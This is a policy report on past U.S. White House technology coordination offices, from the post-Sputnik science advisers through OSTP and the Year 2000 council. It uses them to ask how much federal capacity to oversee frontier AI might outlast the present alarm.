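# What past surges in executive-branch technology coordination reveal about AI safety capacity

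## What a White House coordinating office is and how past surges can be compared

When a technology suddenly becomes urgent, U.S. presidents tend to create an office or enlarge an existing one. Eisenhower brought science advisers into the White House after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Clinton set up a council to prepare the government's computers for the year 2000. Later administrations added offices for cybersecurity, digital services and, most recently, artificial intelligence. "Surge" here means a rapid rise in the attention, staff, money or authority that the executive branch gives to a technology problem. A surge usually centres on a coordinating office, which gets several agencies to act together but does not run most of the programs involved.

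A surge ends when the alarm passes or the presidency changes hands, and officials turn to something else. The question is how much of the government's ability to understand and oversee the technology remains afterward. This is a practical question for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Commerce Department has had a unit that tests these models since 2023, but nobody can yet observe whether its abilities will outlast the present alarm. Several earlier surges have already ended, and they are the nearest thing to evidence.

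Many coordinating offices sit in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the White House offices that serve the president directly. Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1939, after some years of trying to coordinate the New Deal through large councils of cabinet members and agency heads. He eventually admitted that one of these councils had become "too big to do much actual work", as Relyea (2008) recounts in *The Executive Office of the President*. Line agencies, which are departments such as Commerce with their own legal powers and budgets, run the programs themselves. Congress often gives several agencies overlapping pieces of one problem, and Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging the agencies does not solve the difficulties this creates.

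### Who can create an office, and who can end it

The quickest way to create a coordinating office is an executive order, a written directive from the president. To have legal effect, an order must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a later president can generally revoke an order. Congress can nullify one that depends on delegated power. The president who signed an order can undo it just as easily. Nixon created a National Energy Office in April 1973, replaced it in June with an Energy Policy Office, created a Federal Energy Office in December and abolished that one the following June. A president can start a temporary body in the Executive Office of the President with discretionary funds, but needs the consent of Congress, through legislation or appropriations, to keep it going.

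For about half a century presidents had a second route, the reorganization plan. Congress periodically let the president submit a plan for rearranging agencies, and under most versions of the law the plan took effect unless one or both houses voted it down. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such congressional vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress then rewrote the law to require both houses to approve a plan, but the authority lapsed at the end of 1984 before any president used the new procedure.

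In 1973, a single reorganization plan of Nixon's closed both the White House science office, which an earlier plan had created, and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Congress had created by statute in 1958. No president could now close a council created by statute this way, so a statutory office is somewhat safer today than it was then. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, would revive the reorganization authority through 2026 and let plans abolish statutory programs, though both houses would still have to approve each plan. The bill cleared its House committees in January 2026.

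A president cannot abolish a statutory office by order alone, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017) calls coordinating bodies of this type arguably more durable across administrations. But a statutory office still needs money every year, and some statutes expire. A White House office for drug abuse prevention closed in June 1975 because its authorization ran out. In 1981, nine days after taking office, Reagan issued an order abolishing the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a statutory body, before Congress had acted. Congress cut off its funds that June and repealed its authorization later that year.

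Finally, an office can be a unit inside a department. Department heads have wide discretion to set up, merge or close such units as long as they do not contradict a statute. At Commerce, a 1950 reorganization plan transferred nearly all the department's functions to the secretary, who may delegate them to any officer or unit. At Interior, the secretary created the Minerals Management Service by directive in 1982, and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill a later secretary used the same authority to begin splitting it into three new units. Congress can limit this discretion through appropriations, and for some agencies it forbids spending on reorganization without the consent of its appropriations committees. It can also make a unit more secure by naming it in later laws.

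### How an office without programs moves agencies

An office's legal form determines who may close it, but not whether agencies pay attention to it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House science office in 2025, later wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that most White House units outside the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) have "no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds". They can recommend action but not require it, so they have to influence agencies by other means.

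Access to the president is the most valuable of these and the least secure. Troy (2024), in *How Presidents Use White House Policy Councils to Manage Administration Priorities*, gives the example of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who played tennis with the president and controlled the text of memos between agencies. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, with a whole department behind him, had to travel to the White House to change the wording, and rarely had time. Access can also vanish with no change in the law. The Council of Economic Advisers has had a statute since 1946, but in 2003 the White House moved it out of the complex to an office building nearby, after a decade of rivalry with the newer National Economic Council. (A spokesperson called this a space-management issue.)

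Budget review is a more forceful tool. OMB examines every department's spending requests, and Rudalevige (2020) credits it with real, "though hardly omnipotent", leverage over what departments do. It also runs central clearance, which requires departments to submit draft legislation, proposed executive orders and, since the early 1980s, significant regulations to OMB before they go further. A technology office has no such power of its own and usually has to rely on OMB's, which means persuading budget examiners that its problem deserves their time.

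Reporting duties tend to be weaker than they look on paper. They oblige an agency to disclose information, but the agency's behaviour changes only if someone with power reads the report and acts on it. Roosevelt's National Emergency Council required its member agencies to file progress reports, and when he chaired its meetings he could settle disputes on the spot. In 1934 he gave its executive director sweeping new authority. According to Relyea, the director could use that authority effectively only with the president's full support, and the council declined after December 1935.

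Most of the daily work is bringing agencies together. In Ball's account, the staffer finds out which agencies matter and what each counterpart wants, then settles the main points privately, so that the formal meeting only has to confirm them and work through details. Disagreements move up through committees, from working level to deputies to cabinet secretaries, and most never reach the president. *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State* (Nou, 2025) describes a more structured version, in which White House policy councils develop and test options for a regulation with the agency that will write it.

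The remaining means is technical advice, which agencies listen to because the office knows something they don't. It is also the hardest means for a busy coordinating office to keep up. Ball drafted most of the administration's AI strategy in roughly the first two weeks of the job, while there was still time for research. By the end of the first month, Ball had at most about five minutes for each incoming question. An office working at that pace can pass on expertise from elsewhere, but I doubt it could build much of its own.

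### Five parts of capacity, and an office that loses two of them

Capacity has five parts in the comparison that follows: people, knowledge, authority, money, and access to the technology.

People serve on different terms. Career staff expect to stay when the presidency changes hands, and political appointees do not. Detailees are employees on loan from another agency, which often still pays them. Term appointees hold jobs with a fixed end date. Knowledge includes the science, test methods, past results, and who to call in each department. Authority is the legal power to require something of an agency or a company. Congress can take away money without changing the statute. Access means being able to examine the technology itself. The government owned many of the computers involved in the year 2000 problem, whereas private companies hold the frontier AI models.

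Technical competence is an office's ability to test, understand and judge a technology without relying on those who sell it. It requires people, knowledge and access at the same time. Authority and money can help an office acquire these but cannot replace them.

A hypothetical case shows how they can diverge. Suppose that after a run of fires at grid storage plants, Congress creates an Office of Battery Safety with $20 million a year and the power to request data from manufacturers. Its 40 staff include 24 engineers, of whom six are career employees, ten are detailees from national laboratories and eight are term appointees. The manufacturers, nervous about the fires, voluntarily provide prototype cells, and the engineers test them to destruction in a rented laboratory.

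Three years later, the fires are out of the news and there is a new president. The detailees have returned to their agencies on schedule, the eight term appointments have expired, and four of the six career engineers have taken jobs with manufacturers. A new director fills the vacancies with lawyers and communications staff, who are skilled at answering letters from Congress. The manufacturers stop sending cells, which no rule had required them to do, and the laboratory money now goes to a contractor who summarises the manufacturers' own test results.

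The office still has its name, statutory authority, $20 million and 40 staff, but it has lost nearly all of its knowledge and access. If a senator asks whether a new cell design is likely to catch fire, the office can only repeat what the manufacturer has told it. This happened without anyone breaking a law or signing an order, and the change would not show up in the budget or the organization chart.

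Something similar happened at the Interior Department, though the issue was independence rather than expertise. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee to oversee reform of the department's management of American Indian trust funds. In 1999 the secretary placed a principal deputy, whom the secretary appointed, between the trustee and most of the trustee's staff. The statutory office remained, but the trustee resigned within days, reportedly over the loss of independence, according to the Congressional Research Service.

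Survival alone is a poor measure of an office's capacity. Relyea concludes that an EOP unit lasts largely because it is useful to the president, perhaps as a manager, a national symbol, or a place for patronage. An office can serve as a symbol or a place for patronage without being able to test anything.

### The cases and the questions

The first case is the line of presidential science advisers from Sputnik to the law of 1976 that gave their office a statute. The year 2000 effort follows, a coordination problem with an immovable deadline. The White House cybersecurity offices since 2001 have had to influence agencies that run their own networks. The US Digital Service, the government technology team 18F and the Commerce office for semiconductor subsidies all needed technical staff in a hurry. A further group consists of statutory offices, including those that coordinate federal research,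 some of which lasted while others moved or stood empty. The federal AI offices of 2023 to 2026 come after these, and the same six questions apply to every case:

1. What was the trigger? It might be a shock, a known date, or a long argument inside government that someone finally won.
2. How fast did the office start? The useful measure runs to the day when staff could do the work, since signing an order takes an afternoon.
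3. What was its legal basis, and did that change later?
4. Where did the staff come from, and on what terms?
5. What power did it have over agencies, its own or borrowed?
6. What happened to it under the next president? This needs two answers, one for the office and one for its competence.

### What a handful of cases can support

This report compares only a few cases, chosen partly because hearings, audits and memoirs documented them. It probably misses offices that did their jobs quietly or faded before anyone wrote about them, and it is hard to know which way this biases the comparison. The cases are also not independent, because several of them involve the White House science office.

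A comparison like this can show how a failure happens. If an office lost its engineers because they were on loan and the loans expired, one can check whether a present-day office depends on similar loans. Six or seven cases chosen in this way cannot show how often such failures happen, and even a full count would be difficult. Relyea profiles nearly sixty EOP units between 1939 and 2008, but many are the same office under successive names. The Office of Defense Mobilization went through four new names from 1958 to 1968 before Nixon abolished it in 1973, and whether that counts as one closure or five depends on whether each renaming is treated as the end of an office.

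The cases differ most in whether the problem had an end date. The year 2000 problem did, so closing that office soon afterwards was not a failure. Because frontier AI has no end date, that closure is a weak guide to what should happen to an AI office once public attention moves on, though the year 2000 effort's lessons about starting quickly may carry over reasonably well.

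## How alarm creates an office: science advisers from Sputnik to the 1976 law

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle, a pattern in how Americans attend to public problems. At first, few people other than specialists care about a problem. Then some event alarms the public and makes people suddenly confident that the problem can be fixed. Once they realize what a fix would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the problem enters a long last stage in which people notice it only occasionally. Downs used the environment as his example and offered no measurements.

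Downs wrote mostly about the public and was vague about when in the cycle the government acts. The steps inside government are fairly easy to follow in the case of the science advisers. Frightened people demand a visible response. The president appoints an adviser, because an appointment takes days and a new department can take years. The adviser needs staff, and the staff need a budget and a legal basis, which may come only after the alarm has faded.

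The aftermath of an alarm is less bleak than the issue-attention cycle suggests. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of federal organizations between 1933 and mid-1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, as Downs would predict. But in defense, transportation and three other areas, activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak than before it, and officials typically replaced an office with a successor aimed at the same problem. The count covers changes to the organization chart, so it doesn't show whether a successor kept its predecessor's experts or only its files.

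### A committee that already existed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. Early in November, Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of MIT, his special assistant for science and technology. Part of Killian's job was to visibly reassure a shaken public that competent people had the missile and space programs under control, and he had the prestige to make this believable. So did George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who succeeded him in 1959. Both men could also see the president easily and routinely attended National Security Council meetings.

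The speed owed a good deal to a much less publicized decision in 1951, when Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization to give independent advice on defense research. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with Killian in the chair. Downs's cycle fits poorly here because it starts from neglect. Many of the scientists had worked together in the weapons and radar laboratories of the Second World War and already understood missiles, so Sputnik changed their standing far more than their knowledge.

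### Several hundred advisers and a staff of a dozen

PSAC's 18 members served staggered four-year terms and met two days a month. They supervised panels on particular subjects, which drew in several hundred more scientists. The full-time staff included only a dozen or so scientists, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise the government. The White House could therefore consult leading physicists on rocket engines one month and submarine detection the next without employing them.

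The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) described an example in a secret memorandum to Killian. In a report dated January 10, 1958, N. C. Christofilos proposed a military use for electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field. PSAC suggested a study to work out the theory, and the University of California's Radiation Laboratory held one from February 10 to 21. The speculative paper had received a serious review within six weeks, using people and a building that PSAC borrowed.

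The panels mattered most as a check on the departments, which tended to recommend their own programs. Budget examiners had little means of judging whether a proposed missile would work. PSAC and its staff could tell them, and they advised the Budget Bureau, OMB's predecessor, as well as the president. This gave PSAC some influence over what the departments built, even though it had no formal power.

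The founding of NASA is a good example of advice changing a decision. Eisenhower at first leaned toward leaving space to the Defense Department, which already had the rockets. Killian and PSAC favoured a separate civilian agency, and Congress created one in 1958. *In War and Peace*, a memoir by a later science adviser (Stever, 2002), lists NASA's founding among the early advisers' accomplishments, along with a new emphasis on solid-fuel engines for long-range missiles.

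The arrangement was cheap and fast, but most of the knowledge left with the panel members, who would come back only if a president asked them. The small staff did not become a formal office until 1962, more than four years after Sputnik. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's adviser, needed more people, and a reorganization plan created the Office of Science and Technology (OST) with Wiesner as director. Congress now paid for the staff and could question the office, but it had no oversight of the director's other role as personal adviser to the president. Stever remembered this as confusing at times but workable.

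### How the advisers lost their standing

By Stever's account, the decline began under Kennedy, when the advisers still looked strong. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, greatly enlarged the National Security Council's staff, which took over the defense questions that had made the scientists' reputation. The science office meanwhile took on the environment, food and, in time, energy. Physicists can say with some confidence whether a solid-fuel engine will work, but the advisers gave more qualified answers to questions such as how strict a car emission standard should be, which depends partly on who pays. Newer White House bodies, such as the Council on Environmental Quality, claimed some of the same subjects. As the Vietnam War went on, Johnson and his political staff began to lose confidence in the scientists.

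In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article on missile defense in *Scientific American*. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin calls it a public summary of work they had done in PSAC panels. Early in 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund a missile defense system called Safeguard, and made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments about it. Former PSAC members, consultants and past science advisers criticized the plan before congressional committees. One senator said he could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported deployment.

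Garwin reported to Nixon in March 1969 on the supersonic transport, a proposed American rival to Concorde. A separate panel of Nixon's appointees generally thought the aircraft unsound on economic and environmental grounds, as American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* recounts. Nixon announced in September that the country would build it anyway. The panel's report stayed in the Transportation Department until Representative Henry Reuss made it public.

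Garwin's report remained secret. In April 1970 Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, wrote to Reuss that the White House would not release the report and that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". *Advice and Dissent* describes this as an evident attempt to deceive Reuss about the report's conclusions. Garwin later testified to Congress, which stopped paying for the aircraft in March 1971.

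DuBridge had resigned by then. The administration had cut research support by 20 percent or more in some fields, and he could not reverse the cuts. Time's *DuBridge's Exit* gives age as the official reason for his resignation, but friends spoke of his dismay at attacks from fellow scientists. PSAC had always been partly an advocate for science funding, and its constituents expected it to get results.

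Missile defense and the supersonic transport were prominent public controversies, and the advisers suffered because their subjects drew too much attention. Their experience does not look much like the gradual decline of interest that Downs described.

### Where the work went in 1973

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) learned that it was being disbanded in the fall of 1972, at a meeting on how to improve its relations with the president. Stever arrived late and met the members coming out. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him. In January 1973 Nixon announced the reorganization plan that closed the Office of Science and Technology (OST). Congress had 60 days to object. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants," and Congress let the deadline pass.

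OST's civilian work went to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university research, and its defense work went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Stever, the NSF's director, also became science adviser and at first reported to the president through the treasury secretary. After scientists complained, the administration promised in July 1973 that he would report directly to the president.

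OST's functions moved to the NSF much more easily than its staff did. Stever tried to recruit them but had little luck, because many were bitter and others thought that leaving the White House was a step down. He set up a new policy office inside the foundation and brought in a naval officer to run it. He could not rebuild the panels, because the White House detested even PSAC's name. The organization chart showed a succession of the kind Peters and Hogwood counted, but most of the working knowledge was gone.

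### Did independence cost PSAC its place?

Burger (1980) argues in *Science at the White House* that the office was too conscientious for its own good and that its work came to hurt the White House politically, so Nixon's hostility to academics does not by itself explain the closure. Stever agrees that the public attacks on Nixon's programs were an immediate reason, but calls that explanation alone "simplistic" because animosity had been building for a long time.

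The order of events favours Stever's account, since the advisers had lost most of their defense work, and much of Johnson's confidence, before Nixon took office. Nixon's plan also closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the space council, which were not known for scientific dissent. Independence had not hurt the early advisers. Stever credits them with killing "some truly bad ideas" in military technology, and Eisenhower thought highly of them at the time. But they were contradicting the departments on the president's behalf, whereas by 1969 their colleagues and successors were publicly contradicting the president himself.

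One reply is that advisers cannot stay useful if their findings come out at hearings, because a president who expects that will stop asking them for advice. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* reports a discussion among past and present advisers who faced a dilemma, because their advice has to stay confidential to be useful, yet their authority comes from public acceptance of their expertise. George Keyworth, Reagan's first science adviser, went further in 1981. He told scientists that acting as their "inside lobbyist" would only reduce his influence in the White House, as Sargent and Shea (2014) recount in *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*.

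Public criticism by science advisers damaged the White House's trust in PSAC, but their private advice already counted for little in the disputes over missile defense and the supersonic transport. On missile defense, Nixon had already turned to the Pentagon. On the supersonic transport, Garwin reported privately, Nixon went ahead, and the White House kept the report secret. Public silence would have preserved little influence over either decision. It might have preserved some over other decisions, and that was probably the greater loss, because the White House came to distrust the whole committee, including members who had said nothing in public. Many of the critics were former members or consultants, whom PSAC could hardly have controlled.

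A later committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), has been more cautious. George H. W. Bush created it in 1990, and every president from Clinton to Biden re-established it. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), based on 19 interviews with former members, finds that PCAST does much of its work in private and can test its recommendations on officials before publishing them. One member called it a "reflection of the executive branch". It also lends visible support to the president's initiatives. The study also finds that privacy makes debate more candid, so working in private doesn't necessarily make a committee timid. Still, a committee that clears its conclusions with officials is poorly placed to tell the public that a favoured program will not work.

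Public dissent probably explains why PSAC ended when it did, and so bitterly. But PSAC had already begun losing influence, and would likely have kept losing it without the dissent.

### What Congress wrote into law

Specialists pressed for the office's return without a new shock like Sputnik. Twenty days after Nixon left office, the National Academy of Sciences (1974) wrote to Ford's counsel asking for an early meeting about how the president might get competent scientific advice. The House science committee was already studying how the government organized science. Ford wanted to restore the office, and to do so by legislation rather than by order. Some of his domestic policy staff had served under Nixon and were reluctant to lose influence to a replacement for the office they had helped close. The decision memo stalled for weeks until Vice President Rockefeller took it to the Oval Office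 himself and got it signed.

Congress wanted a permanent science advisory office. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020) describes how earlier presidents often disbanded advisory boards that lacked a statute, and later presidents built new ones when they needed advice. The Senate first passed a bill for a three-person council, while the House preferred an office under a single director. Senator Edward Kennedy then proposed that the director set funding levels for federal science programs and that the president give reasons for departing from them. The administration objected strongly, Kennedy gave way, and Ford signed the compromise on May 11, 1976, more than three years after Nixon had announced the closure.

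The law created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with a Senate-confirmed director and up to four associate directors. The director advises the president and helps OMB with its annual review of research budgets. Without Kennedy's clause, OSTP cannot set funding levels, and it does not review agencies' budget proposals before OMB receives them. Congress left it to each president to decide how much influence the office would have.

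The act also set up an outside advisory committee and a council of agencies to coordinate research. By 1978 Carter, who still had the reorganization-plan power, had abolished the committee and put the council on the weaker footing of an executive order.

Presidents also decide the director's rank. Clinton and Obama made their directors assistants to the president, a title that brings better access. George W. Bush did not, nor did Trump in his first term. Biden put his science adviser in the cabinet.

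### Staff and vacancies since 1976

OSTP pays only a minority of the people who work there. The rest are mainly detailees, along with fellows and people on temporary assignment from universities or other outside bodies. The fellows are mostly recent PhDs who stay for a year, and outside organizations often pay their salaries. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) and its 2020 history. The last row comes from Dean Ball's interview about working at OSTP in 2025, cited earlier, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

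| Period | Paid by OSTP | Borrowed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | peak of 36 in the mid-1990s | about 60 near the end |
| George W. Bush | not given | 30 to 40 detailees a year |
| Obama | not given | about 30 at the start, about 70 at the end |
| Trump, February 2020 | 25, plus 3 consultants | 43 |
| Biden, October 2022 | about 33 | roughly 100, by subtraction from a list of 136 names |
| Trump, summer 2025 | 25 to 30 people in all | included in the total |

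Some of these figures count full-time equivalents and others count heads, but that difference is too small to explain the swings. A new president can shrink the office without layoffs by letting staff loans run out. Some scientists have argued for more career staff, on the model of OMB, which had 469 full-time equivalents in 2021. Borrowed specialists are attractive because they cost OSTP little or nothing, but in January 2023 Senator Charles Grassley questioned whether outside funding of their salaries created conflicts of interest.

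The length of vacancies at the top of OSTP has also varied widely. After January 2017 the office had no confirmed director for almost two years, until the Senate approved Kelvin Droegemeier in January 2019. In 2018 the staff on its own payroll fell to 19, the lowest level since at least 1993, and by May 2019 Trump had still appointed nobody to PCAST. Under Biden, Eric Lander resigned in February 2022 after a White House inquiry found credible evidence of bullying, and the Senate took seven months to confirm his successor, Arati Prabhakar. A year after Lander left, all the associate director posts were vacant and people in unconfirmed positions were running the policy teams. The gap after January 2025 lasted only about two months. In March the Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios, who had been an associate director in Trump's first term.

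In 2025 OSTP had a confirmed director early and very few staff. Ball, who had just left the office, had heard from former staff that it employed about 150 people under Biden. He argued that the smaller office did considerably more, partly because large teams fight over responsibilities. Killian's example lends this some support, since he also had a small staff. But Killian could call on PSAC's panels, and Ball attributes much of the newer office's influence to circumstances. Trump gave it the lead on AI strategy within days of taking office, and in late May a reorganization of the National Security Council moved a good deal of technology policy to OSTP by default.

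That reversed what had happened under Kennedy, when a growing National Security Council took work away from the science advisers. By Ball's account, the change made OSTP stronger inside the White House but may have weakened it against the departments, because OSTP lost a powerful ally in arguments with cabinet secretaries. Thirty people with the president's backing can write a strategy and run the meetings that carry it out, but they would need outside panels or many more specialists to check a department's technical claims, as PSAC did with missiles.

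## Coordinating to a fixed deadline: the Year 2000 computer problem

To save scarce memory, early programmers recorded years with two digits, and later programmers built new systems on top of their code. From January 1, 2000, many of these systems would read "00" as 1900 and either produce wrong results or stop running.

A fixed deadline prompted this surge, whereas Sputnik prompted the one in science advising, and people are slow to become alarmed about a distant deadline. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996, and that year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Clinton to put a presidential aide in charge. Clinton waited until February 4, 1998, when less than 23 months remained. The White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), the order he signed that day, created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Its chairman, John Koskinen,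 began work on March 9 and first met the full council on April 16, ten weeks after the order, according to Washington Technology (1998).

### A chairman and a planned staff of three

The order gave Koskinen the rank of assistant to the president. Agency heads had to give the problem their highest priority and supply information and people when he asked. Each department had to send the council an official with enough authority to commit its resources. But Koskinen could not cut a budget or dismiss anyone, and he described the job as "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst" (Nextgov, *Council chair to be 'facilitator'*, 1998). In the first weeks, he told reporters to expect a staff of two professionals and one assistant (Government Executive, 1998).

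Koskinen had also coordinated the agencies through two government shutdowns as OMB's deputy director for management from 1994 to 1997, and he said in *The Interview* that he knew almost all the senior executives across the government as a result. The council's vice chair, Sally Katzen, had overseen the agencies' Year 2000 plans at OMB, and OMB's director had to join Koskinen in reporting to the president every quarter. It would have been clear to agencies that the council was connected to the office that reviewed their budgets.

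Independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission usually keep their distance from White House initiatives. Koskinen (2020) recalled inviting them anyway, and all agreed to join. They were useful because much of the danger lay in banks, telephone networks and power companies, which the White House did not run. At an early meeting, the members listed 25 such areas of concern. For each one, a federal agency recruited the national trade associations into a working group. Some associations protested that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organized operations.

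Company lawyers were a bigger obstacle. They warned that sharing repair information with competitors might break antitrust law, and that a mistaken statement could bring a lawsuit. Koskinen asked Congress for a law limiting this liability, and Congress passed one in October 1998.

Clinton added the last piece in June 1999, when he amended the order to create an Information Coordination Center inside the General Services Administration. Existing emergency centers could follow a hurricane across five states, but nobody could take in reports from every state, industry and foreign country on one night. About 175 to 200 people staffed the new center, many of them officials on loan from agencies, and they rated each sector green, yellow or red. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted a late start and trouble in a December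 rehearsal, but judged that the center had done its job.

### Why agencies answered the questions

Among these cases, the Year 2000 effort is the clearest exception to the usual weakness of reporting duties.

Each agency began by listing its "mission-critical" systems, the ones it needed to do its work. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems, so many agencies had to find out what they owned. From May 1997, the 24 largest departments and agencies told OMB every quarter how many of the listed systems could handle the new dates, and OMB passed the results to Congress. Later that year, OMB began sorting the agencies into three tiers. It put four in the bottom tier for showing too little evidence of progress, twelve in the middle tier because it had concerns about them, and eight in the top tier because it was satisfied with them. In 1998, it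 required agencies in the lower two tiers to report monthly, and Vice President Gore and Koskinen met the leaders of the agencies that were furthest behind.

Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee, turned the same information into letter grades, which a cabinet secretary could understand without knowing computer code. Early in 1998 he gave three As and five Fs (Government Executive, 1998). The Energy Department later told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, that the grades had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them.

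In October 1998, the reports also led Congress to set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which agencies could request through OMB. An agency that admitted a system was unfinished could now seek money to finish it, so it had less reason to hide the problem.

GAO checked much of this work and issued more than 160 reports and testimony statements on the problem. In January 1998 its auditors found the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) severely behind, with no central program, no overall strategy and an incomplete list of its critical systems. The agency set up a strong program office in response, and Koskinen joined its head and the transportation secretary at monthly meetings. By September 1999 GAO judged the FAA's progress excellent.

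OMB and Horn had built most of this loop before the council existed and before Koskinen arrived. Koskinen added a full-time senior official who turned up in person when the numbers were bad. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement this produced.

Reporting was less strict outside government because companies did it voluntarily. Koskinen pressed the working groups to publish their progress quarterly. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40 percent finished would cause panic, and Koskinen answered that people would trust an industry that admitted it was not done. The first summary came out in January 1999. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that the summary was almost entirely about how the sectors were coordinating and had little quantitative information on readiness.

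### The numbers, and what they left out

In May 1997, 21 percent of the large agencies' mission-critical systems were compliant. The figure reached 79 percent in February 1999 and 93 percent that May, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). By December it was 99.9 percent. The government's own target for finishing was March 1999, and 13 of the 24 agencies met it.

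The 93 percent represented 5,780 of 6,190 systems. Of the 410 left, 264 belonged to the Defense Department. In February, agencies had reported that 79 percent of systems were finished and 1,354 were not, which implies a list of at least 6,300, so perhaps a hundred or more systems left the list during the spring. Agencies were retiring some old systems, which is a sensible way to deal with faulty ones, but it means that repairs do not account for all of the rise from 79 to 93 percent.

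The federal cost estimate also grew. It was $4.7 billion in May 1998, and Koskinen expected it to rise by perhaps 20 or 30 percent, according to Government Executive's *Koskinen* (1998). The final figure was about $8.3 billion, some 77 percent more. But Koskinen was right that time and personnel were tighter limits than money. Unlike the federal digital teams of the 2010s, the council did not recruit programmers. The personnel office let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay or pension, and let them pay allowances to programmers who might otherwise leave.

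### GAO asks for a stricter chairman

In April 1998 GAO praised the council's creation but wanted its chairman to demand more of agencies. According to GCN's *GAO: 2000 czar must be stricter with agencies*, GAO thought agencies had spent too long assessing the problem and might not finish everything. It wanted the White House to decide which systems mattered most to health, safety, security and the economy, and to have agencies fix those first. GAO also wanted independent reviews because it was uneasy that OMB relied mainly on agencies' own reports.

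Koskinen replied that ranking would come later and that, for the moment, agencies should work on all their mission-critical systems.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) includes both the recommendations and the responses to them. OMB asked 41 more organizations about their progress and had nine of them report quarterly. It required agencies to arrange independent verification and to write contingency plans for their core work. OMB took some of these steps in March and April, before GAO published the report, because GAO had already sent the council a draft.

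The government moved much more slowly on priorities. In late March 1999, almost eleven months after the report, OMB named 42 "high-impact" programs (later 43), such as food stamps and Medicare, and gave each a lead agency to test it from end to end with the states and companies involved. By then agencies had repaired most of their systems, so the list helped them test whole programs but came too late to help them decide what to fix first, which was GAO's original point. GAO eventually marked all its recommendations as implemented, which seems generous for this one. Koskinen's decision turned out well because the agencies finished nearly everything. If they had run out of time, they might have left a vital system broken while repairing a trivial one.

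### A closure planned from the start

The council issued its final report on March 29, 2000, and closed two days later, according to The IT Law Wiki. Few people objected to the closure, but there was an argument over the coordination center, which had cost $50 million and which OMB dismantled in May.

In February attackers had flooded large websites with traffic, and the center looked like a ready-made place to respond to such attacks. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG offered to pay for a year's operations if the government would host it. *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) reported that Katzen, by then at OMB, answered that the administration had always meant to close the center after the leap-year check, and that cybersecurity was "a different phenomenon, a much more challenging phenomenon". About $4 million of equipment went to the Federal Emergency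 Management Agency, which had no plan to build another command center with it.

Katzen and Koskinen both said the center had succeeded because of the working relationships people formed there, and that these did not depend on a building. Critics agreed about the relationships but expected them to fade without a place to meet. An official at one of the companies complained that the government did not answer the offer until it was too late. In Nextgov's *Y2K center closing shop* (2000), Bruce McConnell, who headed the international Year 2000 center, predicted that agencies would probably remember how to work together when the next crisis came. Koskinen, who had the widest contacts of anyone involved, left that autumn to become city administrator of the District of Columbia.

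All this happened under the president who had created the council. The case is therefore evidence of what remains after an orderly closure, but not of how such an office survives a new president.

### What the agencies kept

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (September 2000) gives the fullest account. By then, many agencies had an inventory of their systems. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had also mapped how its systems connected to one another and to outside partners, and was already using the map for other projects. The State Department kept its test plans and its methods for tracking software changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought it was better prepared for several emergencies at once. Federal technology chiefs had formed joint committees with their state counterparts.

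Much of this is self-reporting from agencies that had just had a success. Nine of the 24 large agencies gave GAO formal accounts of what they had learned, which GAO did not verify. In the same report, GAO cited recent audits that had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies, including poor control over software changes and weak or missing plans for keeping services running, two areas that the Year 2000 effort had supposedly strengthened. The inventories probably did last for a while, since they were useful to whoever inherited them, but they would go out of date unless someone kept asking for updates.

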